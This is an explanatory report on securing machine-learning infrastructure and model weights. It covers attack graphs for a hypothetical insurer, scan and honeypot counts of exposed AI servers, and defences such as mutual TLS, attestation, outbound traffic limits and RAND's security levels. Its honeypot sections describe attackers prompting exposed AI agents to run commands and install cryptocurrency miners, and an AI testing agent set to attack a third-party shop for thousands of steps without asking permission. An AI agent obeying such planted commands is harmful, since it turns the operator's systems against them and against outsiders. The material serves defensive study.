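Suppose Marrowby's document worker, which turns scanned accident reports into text, runs in a container on one of the inference cluster's machines. Every machine in that cluster has a folder containing the credential for object storage. The attacker wants the weights of the fraud model and starts with control of either the message broker or the web server's BMC.

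| Edge | From | To | Why control gives access | Could Marrowby remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Message broker | Document worker | The worker unpickles every message | Yes, by changing the message format |
| b | Document worker | Storage credential | The worker's container can read the shared folder | Yes, by not attaching the folder |
| c | Storage credential | Object storage | The credential allows reading of all models | No, the inference server needs it |
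| d | Object storage | Weights | The files are there | No |
| e | Web server's BMC | Inference server's BMC | Both are on one management network | Yes, with filter rules |
| f | Inference server's BMC | Inference server | Console and boot options | No, administrators need them for repairs |
| g | Inference server | Weights | The server has loaded them | No |
| h | Inference server | Storage credential | The server uses it to fetch models | No |

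From the broker, the attacker sends a forged message to run code in the document worker, then reads the credential and downloads the weights (edges a, b, c and d). From the web server's BMC, the attacker moves to the inference server's BMC, gets into the server as NVIDIA's researchers did, and copies the weights (edges e, f and g).

The two paths share no edges, so Marrowby must remove at least two edges to cut both. An attacker on the inference server could also take the storage credential and download the weights, following another path through edges e, f, h, c and d.

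Removing b and e cuts every path, because those from the broker all use b and those from the web server's BMC all use e. Two is the smallest number of edges that can do this. This is an instance of Menger's theorem, by which the smallest number of edges whose removal separates a starting point from a target equals the largest number of paths between them that share no edge. The two starting nodes count as one for the theorem. Computers can find such a set of edges quickly, even in graphs with thousands of nodes.

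There can be more than one smallest set. There are 12 ways to choose one edge from each of the two main paths, and all but two of them (g with a, and g with b) also close the detour. But a, b and e are the only edges Marrowby can do without, so its only choices are a with e and b with e.

Removing b is better than removing a, because an attacker might reach the worker without going through the broker. For example, a customer might upload a scanned report that exploits a bug in the worker's conversion software. With b gone, the attacker would control the worker but would not have the credential.

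### What the graph leaves out

Every edge in the graph counts the same, however difficult it is to use. An engineer could give each edge a probability, but the right number depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95%. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face failed, yet the attack still succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, since repeating the same mistake gives the same result, but the models changed tactics when something failed. A difficult step therefore gives less protection against software that can keep trying for days than against a person who gets tired.

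The graph also doesn't show what the defenders would notice. The path from Marrowby's broker might leave only normal-looking downloads in the logs, while the path through the BMC probably requires a restart that interrupts the claims handlers' work. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the July intrusion, but the attack had lasted from July 9 to July 13.

The graph leaves out flaws that nobody knows about. Before September 2024, few engineers would have drawn an edge from a GPU container to its host. If Marrowby's document worker uses a GPU, the attacker could escape from its container to the host and read the credential from the host's own copy of the folder. Removing b would then no longer help, and Marrowby would have to move the worker to a machine that doesn't have the credential.

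Wiz recommends designing systems as if such a flaw exists, with at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, between tenants. Adding that barrier has become easier for GPU work. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands* (2026) reports that NVIDIA announced GPU support for Kata Containers, lightweight virtual machines that operators can manage like containers.

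Virtual machines can also fail to isolate an attacker. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code that a researcher demonstrated on the live service of the cloud company Vercel. Each network packet from his virtual machine could bring back about 32 bytes of the host's memory, and he could send as many packets as he liked. On his own test machines, he also used the flaw to take full control of the host. Vercel said that nobody in its security challenge had shown access to a customer's files or secrets, and there were no known attacks. But almost every large cloud relies on the same layer of the kernel to keep customers apart, so Vercel's attack graph was not the only one missing this path.

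## What internet scans and honeypots have measured

An attack graph shows how an intruder could move through Marrowby's systems, but not how many real systems are open to such attacks or how often anyone tries them. Most public evidence on those questions comes from internet scans and honeypots. In an internet scan, researchers send a harmless request to a very large number of addresses and record which ones answer. Honeypots are decoy servers that researchers use to record what strangers do to them. Neither method measures how many real systems attackers have broken into.

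### Exposed, vulnerable and compromised

A server is exposed if outsiders can reach it, vulnerable if an attack would work against it as it is set up, and compromised if an attacker has got in. If Marrowby put its model gateway on the internet by mistake, the gateway would be exposed, but it might not be vulnerable if it ran a fixed version and required a login. A server can also be vulnerable without being exposed, like the Ray programs on private laptops that attackers could attack through a developer's browser.

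Scans measure exposure directly, but researchers usually infer vulnerability from the version number a server reports, because testing an attack on someone else's machine could damage it and is illegal in many countries. This inference can be wrong in both directions. Some ChromaDB servers with an affected version number run the Rust program, which doesn't have the flaw, while a fully updated Ray server may still accept jobs from anyone. To confirm a compromise, investigators usually need access to the machine itself or to the attacker's own systems.

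### Counting Ollama servers

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers differ by a factor of more than 20, partly because they cover different lengths of time. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) probed Ollama's default port on every IPv4 address (the older form of internet address) once a day for a year, starting in February 2025. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 293 days of scanning with Censys, a company that indexes internet-connected machines. longform.social compared what Censys and Shodan listed at a single point in time.

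| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 13,000 | Addresses that answered on an average day (Xu and colleagues) |
| 25,000 to 30,000 | Servers that Shodan and Censys listed on May 11, 2026 (longform.social) |
| 152,137 | Different addresses over the whole year (Xu and colleagues) |
| 175,108 | Different hosts over 293 days (SentinelLABS) |
| About 300,000 | Cyera's estimate of May 2026 |

The yearly total is so much higher than the daily one because most addresses soon disappear and others replace them. In the scans by Xu and colleagues, about 26% of addresses appeared on a single day and half appeared on five days or fewer. A small group that stayed for months raised the average to about 31.5 days. The counts are related as follows:

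different addresses = (average per day × days scanned) / average days per address

= (13,254 × 362) / 31.5 ≈ 152,000

The total therefore keeps growing as long as researchers keep scanning, even if the number of servers online stays the same. It also counts a server twice if its provider gives it a new address. SentinelLABS found a similar pattern, with 36% of hosts observed only once and 13% producing about 76% of all observations. An attacker could not have reached close to 175,000 servers on any one day.

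The daily counts were also too low in some respects. About a fifth of the Ollama servers in Shodan's index used ports that Xu and colleagues did not scan. The scans also left out IPv6, the newer form of internet address. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) reports one exposed Ollama server there, but its search covered mainly routers and gateways, where few people would run a language model. According to the paper, this result does not mean that exposure elsewhere in IPv6 is negligible.

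Repeated scans can show whether operators install fixes. For five Ollama flaws, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses running versions too old to include the fix. By the end of the study, at most 2.9% of these addresses reported a fixed version. For one flaw that let attackers bypass authentication, the share of all servers with an old version fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mainly because old servers went offline and new ones started with newer software, rather than because operators installed the fix.

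It is harder to measure what an attacker could do with an exposed server. SentinelLABS found that 48% of hosts advertised support for tool calling. It considers these hosts the most serious risk because they could run code or contact other systems, but that probably overstates the danger. In Ollama, this label means that the model can ask for a tool, which the client program then has to run. The label alone therefore doesn't show that an attacker could run tools on the server.

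### What the Ray figure shows

Lumelsky and Elbaz reported more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. They had evidence of break-ins only at particular clusters, so the figure does not show how many servers were compromised.

Seven months later, the programme for a June 2026 conference talk, published by OWASP (2026), a nonprofit organisation for software security, still gave the figure as 230,000. It correctly called the servers exposed, but the number was probably the old count, since a new count of a changing population would likely have differed.

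Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-48198 · Anyscale · Ray* (2025) gives a much lower estimate of about 2,100 vulnerable Ray servers. That estimate is for the browser flaw, not the missing login that the ShadowRay attackers used, so the two figures measure different things.

The two counts are still hard to reconcile. The browser flaw affected every version of Ray until it was fixed in November 2025, the same month Lumelsky and Elbaz published their figure. If 230,000 real Ray servers had been online then, nearly all should have had the flaw. Decoys may explain part of the gap, and the lower count may have been incomplete, since Positive Technologies does not say how it was made. The lower count is closer to the few thousand servers known at the time of the first campaign. The true number could be far below 230,000, so that figure is a poor basis for estimating the number of victims.

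### Open monitoring of GPUs

Lava, the company that counted exposed BMCs, also searched for DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA program that reads each GPU's temperature, memory use and errors and publishes them on a web page for monitoring software to collect. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, Lava found more than 2,000 servers where anyone could open this page. Across four scans between March and May 2026, these pages listed more than 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million, at nearly 300 organisations.

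The GPU count is more reliable than most counts of addresses because the program reports a unique identifier for every GPU, so a server that changed its address between scans would not add to the total. The GPUs included consumer cards as well as the B300, H200 and H100 models that companies buy for large AI workloads.

An open monitoring page shows outsiders which servers are valuable and how busy they are, though it does not give them control of the GPUs. Lava also found 12,096 servers that exposed details of their fast network cards through a related program, Node Exporter. One of them revealed its exact server model, operating system and firmware versions. An attacker could look up known flaws in those versions without sending the server anything suspicious.

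About a quarter of the DCGM Exporter servers also exposed profiling endpoints, which developers use to study a program's performance. Some of these endpoints keep a request open for as long as the caller specifies. An attacker could open many such requests at once until the exporter ran out of memory and crashed (CVE-2026-47483), which might also slow training or inference on the same machine. Lava first attributed the problem to the operators' settings but then reproduced it with NVIDIA's unmodified official container.

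NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.2 and published a bulletin on July 28, 2026. Version 4.8.2 fixes it, and current versions leave profiling off by default. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) listed no known exploitation on the day of publication.

It is often unclear who is responsible for such pages on rented machines. Lava linked 71 of the exposed DCGM Exporters to Voltage Park, a GPU cloud provider, which said its customers had installed all of them. Voltage Park's security team then contacted those customers.

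### What honeypot totals count

Honeypot operators count requests, sessions or attempts, and one persistent program can produce most of the total. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions against the company's Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in eleven days. GreyNoise attributes these sessions to a professional attacker because both addresses had previously tried to exploit more than 200 other vulnerabilities. The company thinks another campaign in the same data probably came from security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

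A decoy's design also affects how many requests it receives. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four imitation Ollama servers for 84 days, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. At each site, one decoy always gave the same answers, while the other kept a record of a visitor's earlier requests and could do simple sums. The two simpler decoys received 203,303 requests and the two more realistic ones 87,584, although about the same number of addresses contacted each pair.

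About 79% of the 290,887 requests only queried the server's version or its models. Some probably came from legitimate indexing services, so not all the requests should be counted as attacks. Of the 2,793 addresses, 65% contacted only one of the four honeypots, which suggests that a single honeypot misses most active sources.

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on decoys that imitated inference servers, gateways and agents. An August 2026 post from Wiz describes 90 days of attacks on a similar range of software but gives no totals, so its examples show which methods attackers use but not how common those methods are.

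GreyNoise, Zenity and Wiz, like most of the companies behind the scans, sell security products or services, so they have an interest in reporting large numbers and alarming examples. The university researchers have no such product to sell, and Elzer and colleagues recorded many of the same methods, including attempts to install miners and read credentials. The university studies are good evidence for the vendors' accounts of what attackers try, but not for any estimate of how often the attempts succeed on real servers.

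### What the attackers wanted

Attackers often aimed to mine cryptocurrency, as in the ShadowRay campaigns. On one of Wiz's decoys, an attacker hid a miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder, so that an administrator would be less likely to question it.

Attackers installed other miners through AI agents. Wiz believes they first prompted the agents to run a command that contacted a domain the attackers were watching. If a request reached the domain, the attackers knew that the agent could run commands, and they then used it to install a miner. Wiz saw the commands but not the prompts, which it reconstructed from public examples, so the evidence for the prompting is indirect.

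Provider keys attracted more specialised attacks. Zenity recorded almost 3,000 attempts, from just over 20 addresses, to make a decoy LiteLLM gateway send its keys to servers the attackers controlled. On Wiz's LiteLLM decoys, attackers used tools written by someone who knew LiteLLM's code well to read the master key from the running program's memory, where an ordinary disk search would not have found it.

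Many visitors wanted to use a model at someone else's expense. The two busy addresses in GreyNoise's data tested more than 73 models with harmless prompts such as "hi", apparently to find gateways that would pass requests on to paid services. One group that Zenity observed had used up its own paid credits, then ran a team of AI agents through exposed servers, including one of the decoys.

Attackers also used the decoys to attack others. Zenity describes a case in which someone ran Strix, an AI agent for security testing, through a decoy and directed it at a French online shop. The agent's instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. If this happened on Marrowby's inference server, the shop's investigators might trace the attack to Marrowby.

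Elzer and colleagues saw no attacks on third parties. But honeypots can record only the kinds of attack that their design allows, and these decoys had no language model behind them, so an attacker could not have used them to direct an agent.

### Attackers who use AI agents

Evidence from real victims also points to more automated attacks. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers combined agent software made for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some of the attacks made services unavailable or breached systems. The trade in resold access gives attackers another reason to steal the keys in a model gateway.

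UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes agents that search for systems open to the internet, try lists of weak passwords and misuse API endpoints, without using new flaws. The NCSC said that such tools can find in minutes a weakness that might previously have gone unnoticed for years. An exposed server at Marrowby could stay safe for a long time only because nobody had looked for it, and that protection is disappearing.

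The NCSC's annual report gives a rough idea of how many attacks do real harm. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. These figures are much smaller than the honeypot totals, but they cover only one country, depend on victims noticing and reporting an attack, and do not separate AI systems from other targets.

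### Skilled attackers who want weights

None of these honeypot studies reports the theft of valuable weights, but that is very weak evidence that skilled attackers aren't trying to steal them, because the decoys mostly imitated popular self-hosted tools. An attacker who wants a leading laboratory's unreleased model has no reason to search the internet for Ollama servers, most of which run models that anyone can download.

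Such an attacker would choose a particular laboratory and study its staff, suppliers and internal software. They would probably also check for decoys, as Moore's software could recognise decoy BMCs. We therefore expect honeypots to record almost no attempts of this kind, whether or not skilled attackers are active.

Scans have the same bias, because they only find software that answers on a public address with a response the scanner recognises. A large laboratory may run its own inference server on a private network, where outside scans can't reach it. The laboratory may also have a flat internal network or job schedulers without a login, and still appear in none of these studies. A low number of exposed servers at such a laboratory is a good sign only for its outer defences.

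Scans and honeypots cannot measure every route that attackers use against large organisations. The NCSC found that 88% of incidents at these organisations began with an attack on a public application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. A scan can find the public applications and some of the remote services, but it cannot detect a data scientist's stolen login, which was enough for IBM's testers to reach finished models.

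## Defences and what each one stops

Most attacks that honeypots record would fail if strangers could not reach or use the interface. An attacker with a valid login is harder to stop, so operators also need defences that limit what an intruder can take. No single measure covers every component, and each one slows the system or adds work.

### Logins and mutual TLS

If software requires a login by default, operators don't have to remember to turn one on. This would have kept strangers out of DeepSeek's log database and most Ray clusters. Wiz names six AI tools that ship without a login, including Ollama, ChromaDB and Milvus, and advises operators to treat any such server on the internet as already compromised. A login uses almost no computing time, but someone has to hand out tokens and replace them when staff leave. A login also doesn't stop a customer whose permitted requests stall the server,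 as in the tests on vLLM.

Logins usually protect the connection between a person and a service. Mutual TLS protects connections between services. TLS is the protocol behind HTTPS, in which a browser checks a website's certificate, a signed statement that links a name to a public key. In mutual TLS, both sides present one:

1. Marrowby runs its own certificate authority, which issues a certificate to each service.
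2. When the document worker connects to the message broker, each sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
3. Each checks the authority's signature, and the broker checks whether the document worker may connect.
4. The two agree on a temporary key and encrypt everything they send.

Mutual TLS would have stopped Wiz's researchers from inserting commands into Replicate's unencrypted Redis connection. It would also stop clients without a valid certificate from sending messages to services that unpickle them. But a compromised worker has a valid certificate and can still send a malicious message, which only a safe message format makes harmless.

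Mutual TLS does most of its computation when a connection opens, so it suits control messages. It suits traffic between GPUs less well because ordinary TLS software doesn't handle RDMA transfers, so operators usually isolate that network instead. Certificates also expire, and a forgotten renewal can stop a service completely.

### A separate management network

Network World recommends giving each BMC a dedicated port and putting BMCs on their own virtual network, so that switches keep their traffic separate from other traffic. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA gave similar advice in 2023. If every operator had followed it, Lava's scan would have found almost no BMCs, and outsiders could not have used the false address that got past AMI's login.

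A separate network does not close the internal channel between a server and its own BMC, because commands on that channel never cross a network. Operators have to turn the channel off in the BMC's settings. Marrowby also needs switch rules that stop its BMCs from reaching each other.

A separate management network requires an extra cable and switch port for each server, and administrators can't reach the BMCs if that network fails. Operators can check their setup with OOBscan, a free tool from runZero that tests for known ways around BMC logins. NVIDIA also advises companies to include BMC events in security monitoring and watch for changes in firmware, settings and login behaviour.

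### Short-lived, narrow credentials

A narrow credential gives a program only the access it needs. Marrowby's inference server, for example, needs to read production models but not training data. A short-lived credential expires after perhaps an hour, and the program then proves its identity again to get a new one.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a leaked key. LiteLLM's master key became public in May and still worked in October. If it had expired after a day, it would have been useless to the attacker. A short expiry would also have disabled Microsoft's storage link long before Wiz found it. But expiry does little against an attacker who acts quickly, such as the one who tested stolen Amazon credentials within hours of LiteLLM's October release, or against an intruder who stays on a machine and can collect each new credential as it arrives.

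Repeated identity checks interrupt people's work. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, recommends that anyone who works directly with weights confirm their identity with a hardware key, and do so again if more than about a minute has passed. Anthropic (2026) describes a similar plan from October 2024, in which staff get temporary access to weights only after a hardware prompt, a written justification and a colleague's approval. Programs risk an outage, because if the service that issues their credentials fails, a training run that has lasted for days may stop too.

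### Patching within three days

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued in June 2026, sets deadlines for US federal agencies. One reason CISA (2026) gives for the directive is that AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes five groups.

| Deadline | Which flaws |
|---|---|
| Three days, plus a check for a break-in | Flaws in the KEV catalogue that give full control of the system |
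| Three days | Some others, such as an automatable flaw that gives full control of an internet-facing system |
| 14 days | Most other KEV flaws, and some that are not in the catalogue |
| 60 days | Lower-risk flaws, such as one that gives partial control of an internal system but is easy to automate |
| Next major upgrade | Flaws that meet none of the four risk criteria |

Help Net Security described the three-day group more narrowly than Tenable did, as flaws that rate worst on all four factors. The difference matters for machine learning because, by Tenable's account, an exploited flaw in an internal job scheduler can get the same three-day deadline as one in a public gateway. Ray's browser flaw supports Tenable's reading, because it got that deadline despite mostly threatening laptops and private networks.

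Agencies must follow the full set of deadlines from December 7, 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use. FedRAMP will apply matching rules to cloud providers from the same day, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. Under FedRAMP's rules, providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't.

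Checking for a break-in takes much of the work. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, CISA suggests that staff save the contents of memory before they patch, because a restart would erase them. Staff then search for signs of an intruder on the second day and finish a report on the third.

Few flaws require this much work. In CISA's first analysis, at one large agency, 1% of vulnerability instances fell into the three-day groups and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Even so, three days is much faster than most organisations manage. According to Verizon figures cited by Tenable, organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, and the median time to a complete fix was 43 days.

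An operator who patched within three days would have been safe from Ray's browser flaw for nearly nine months before CISA listed it. The same operator could still have had an LMDeploy server compromised, since an attacker reached Sysdig's decoy within a day of the advisory. Wiz warns that attackers often work from a public fix before the flaw has a CVE number. In such cases, taking the server off the internet is quicker than patching it. Doing so also gives an agency more time under the directive.

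Updating quickly is also risky, because builds that always fetched the newest version of LiteLLM installed the malicious releases. Marrowby could install announced security fixes at once and wait a few days before installing other new releases.

### Roots of trust and attestation

A hardware root of trust is a component whose first code or key an attacker cannot change through software. It checks the first piece of firmware before that firmware runs, and each piece then checks the next. Many servers also keep a record of what they started. For each component, a security chip updates a stored value m:

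m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(component))

H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. Software can add to this record but cannot set m directly, so changing any component or the loading order changes the final value.

Attestation lets another machine check that record. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with m, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares m with a list of approved values. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. Marrowby could keep its weights encrypted and release the key only to servers that pass.

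If IBM's cloud had used attestation to check BMC firmware between customers, it would probably have caught Eclypsium's one-bit change. But attestation covers only what the system measures, and Supermicro's root of trust skipped the BMC's kernel. Attestation also can't detect an undiscovered flaw in approved firmware. The main difficulty is keeping the list of approved values current, because every update changes them and a missing entry locks out a healthy server.

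### How confidential computing keeps the host out

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the host can read the memory of every virtual machine on it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, even if the attacker has full administrator rights on the host. With a GPU it works roughly like this:

1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that it never reveals to the host.
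2. Software inside the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation and agrees on a session key with the GPU.
3. The owner of the weights checks the attestations of both the processor and the GPU, then sends the key that decrypts the weights.
4. The virtual machine encrypts the weights again with the session key and puts them in memory that the host can see. The GPU fetches and decrypts them.
5. The GPU blocks outside attempts to read its working memory, and it encrypts its results before sending them back.

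The host carries the data only in encrypted form, so a dishonest cloud administrator, or an intruder who came in through the BMC, could shut the model down but should not be able to copy it.

This does not protect against flaws in the software inside the virtual machine. An attacker who took over Triton there would be inside the barrier with the weights. RAND therefore recommends that the protected area run only audited, signed code that can output the model's answers and nothing else. GPU calculations run at close to normal speed, but each transfer to or from the GPU needs encryption and extra copying, so loading a large model or moving a cache slows down the most.

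According to RAND, experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting model weights. RAND also noted in 2024 that the GPU versions did not protect against physical attacks.

### What TEE.fail did to the guarantee

A physical attack made public in October 2025 undermined the attestation that the third step depends on. It came a few weeks after two other attacks on protected memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a small circuit that fits between a server's memory module and its socket and copies the signals that pass through. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a general name for such protected areas. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts.

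The signals are encrypted, but Intel's method always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. In simplified form:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the data, C is what appears on the wire, E is encryption with a fixed key, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and T depends only on the key and the address. An observer cannot decrypt C but can tell when the same value appears again.

That was enough to recover a signing key. The signing program writes a table of values to memory, then reads entries from it in an order that depends on the private key. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry and matched later reads to these records, which revealed the key piece by piece. They also had to modify the host's operating system, because their circuit could observe only one of the server's memory channels.

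The stolen key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and the researchers could use it to sign false attestations for any machine. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They could then run unprotected GPU workloads and still pass the checks, without having to break the GPU's encryption.

A false attestation is more dangerous than a leak from one server's memory. Suppose Marrowby rented protected GPUs from a dishonest provider. Marrowby's key service would receive a valid signature from Intel's system and send the key for the weights to an ordinary server, where the provider could copy them. The provider would need to tamper with only one processor, which might be in another building.

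The attack requires physical access, so confidential computing still protects against someone who breaks in over a network. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks, and Intel has said that no microcode update can change the encryption on current processors. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on a list. Both measures require customers to trust guards and the provider's staff, which many had hoped to avoid.

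### Approval by two people

Requiring two people to approve any access to weights would have stopped the attacks in which IBM's testers copied models with one stolen login. RAND applies the same requirement to changes in sensitive code and warns that the system must not include a bypass, such as an option to force a change through.

Two-person approval fails if one attacker controls two accounts, as in LiteLLM's October release. At its higher security levels, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that handles weights, so that someone with several stolen accounts can't push a change through overnight. A similar delay might have given LiteLLM's staff time to notice. It would also hold up urgent repairs, and two-person approval needs a second qualified person available at night.

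### Limits on outbound traffic

A large model takes time to copy, so a slow connection to the outside gives defenders time to react. If a model has N weights, and the thief needs a share f of them at b bits each, sending them at R bits a second takes

t = N × b × f / R seconds.

A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 terabyte. Copying them takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits a second.

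A thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND points out that models still work fairly well with 4 bits per weight, and that in models made of many "experts", even a quarter of the weights might give someone dangerous capabilities. Smaller models take even less time to steal.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, 8 bits each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
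| A trillion weights, 4 bits each | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| A quarter of those weights, 4 bits each | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 8 billion weights, 4 bits each | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 53 minutes |

Marrowby's fraud model might take up only 100 megabytes, which an attacker could copy out in 80 seconds even at the slower speed. Passwords and provider keys are even smaller. To protect data this small, Marrowby would do better to restrict where its servers can connect, which would also have hindered the attacks on Ollama and Ray.

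A patient thief can also stay below the level that sets off an alarm. Copying a terabyte over 90 days takes only about 1 megabit a second, roughly the traffic of one video call. RAND therefore proposes a hardware-enforced limit on the total data leaving the system each year. At 5% of the model's size a year, copying the full terabyte would take 20 years, and copying a quarter of the weights at 4 bits each would take two and a half. RAND recommends setting limits on the assumption that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size.

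A limit this strict could interfere with ordinary work. For the terabyte model, 5% a year is about 1,600 bytes a second. If a token takes four bytes, that allows about 400 tokens a second for all users of one installation, and a busy public service produces far more. Compressing the text would help somewhat. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits, which some called extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

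Quotas for researchers have a similar weakness. RAND suggests limiting each approved researcher to 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. An intruder with one stolen account would need more than ten years to copy 125 gigabytes, but an intruder who controlled all 50 could do it in two and a half months.

Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025. It blocks suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests that someone is copying weights, and it hopes eventually to set limits low enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying them before being noticed. Anthropic says the work also required it to learn how data leaves its systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders.

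### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report lists 38 routes by which someone could steal weights. They fall into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- using existing credentials
- breaking the access controls
- going around the access controls
- attacks specific to AI
- hard-to-reach data and networks, for example through signals that equipment gives off
- physical access
- suppliers
- people, through bribery or extortion, for example

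Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and rated how feasible each attack route is for five classes of attacker. Eight routes were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest.

Each security level (SL) is meant to stop one class of attacker and includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers |
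|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Regular updates, logins with a second factor | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security tests | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two-person approval, no direct reading of weights | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, traffic limits in hardware | 4 |
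| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for those in production use | 8 |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected it to require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not on the top two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

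RAND also connects its levels to government guidance. SL2 includes secure development practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, a set of requirements for contractors that handle sensitive government information. SL1 to SL4 each require a further stage of CISA's model for "zero trust", an approach in which a machine gets no access just for being on the internal network. Ray and PyTorch were instead designed to trust machines on the internal network.

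These levels cover only the theft of weights. A laboratory could meet SL4 and still train on poisoned data. The levels also do not cover theft of the research ideas behind a model. Traffic limits do little to protect these ideas, which may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for such ideas and lists 44 routes for stealing them. Its main recommendation is to divide knowledge among staff so that few people have all of it.

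### What laboratories say about their own level

In May 2025 Anthropic said it had put its ASL-3 standard into effect, with more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. ASL-3 was not equivalent to RAND's SL3. SL3 covers insiders, but that same month Anthropic changed its policy so that ASL-3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy now requires Anthropic's security to protect against insiders too, and it names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic will "strive to advance" its recommendations but commits unilaterally only to other measures, such as keeping at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and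 biological weapons.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026, raises the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* by frontierrisk. This is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The framework sets a target, and frontierrisk criticises it for relying on Google's own judgement with little outside accountability.

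Anthropic's ASL-3 and Google's new standard both aim mainly to stop attackers below the level of leading state groups. Outsiders have limited ways to check how well either company meets its standard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, sensibly leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers. Employees and the board can read the full version, but the public has to rely largely on the company's word.

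### Which defences suit which component

An operator with limited time can start with the defences in the second column, which make each component harder to break into. Those in the third column limit the damage if an attacker still gets in.

| Component | Closing the interface | Limiting the damage | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | Login on every endpoint, fast patching | Narrow provider keys with spending limits | Theft of keys, which are too small for traffic limits to stop |
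| Inference server | Separate login for administrative commands | Confidential computing, outbound limits | Valid requests that slow the server |
| Job scheduler | Login by default, isolated network | Separate credentials for each job, restricted outbound connections | A hostile job from a valid account |
| Notebook and experiment tracker | Login, fast patching | Short-lived credentials | An intruder who acts before they expire |
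| Model registry | Two-person approval of production versions | Signatures that the inference server checks | A model poisoned before anyone signed it |
| Message queues and worker channels | Mutual TLS, safe message formats | Separate permissions for each program | False messages from a compromised program |
| Databases and object storage | Login, separate read and write permissions | Narrow credentials, outbound limits | Slow copying through a valid account |
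| BMC | Separate network, internal channel turned off | Root of trust, attestation | Undiscovered flaws in approved firmware |
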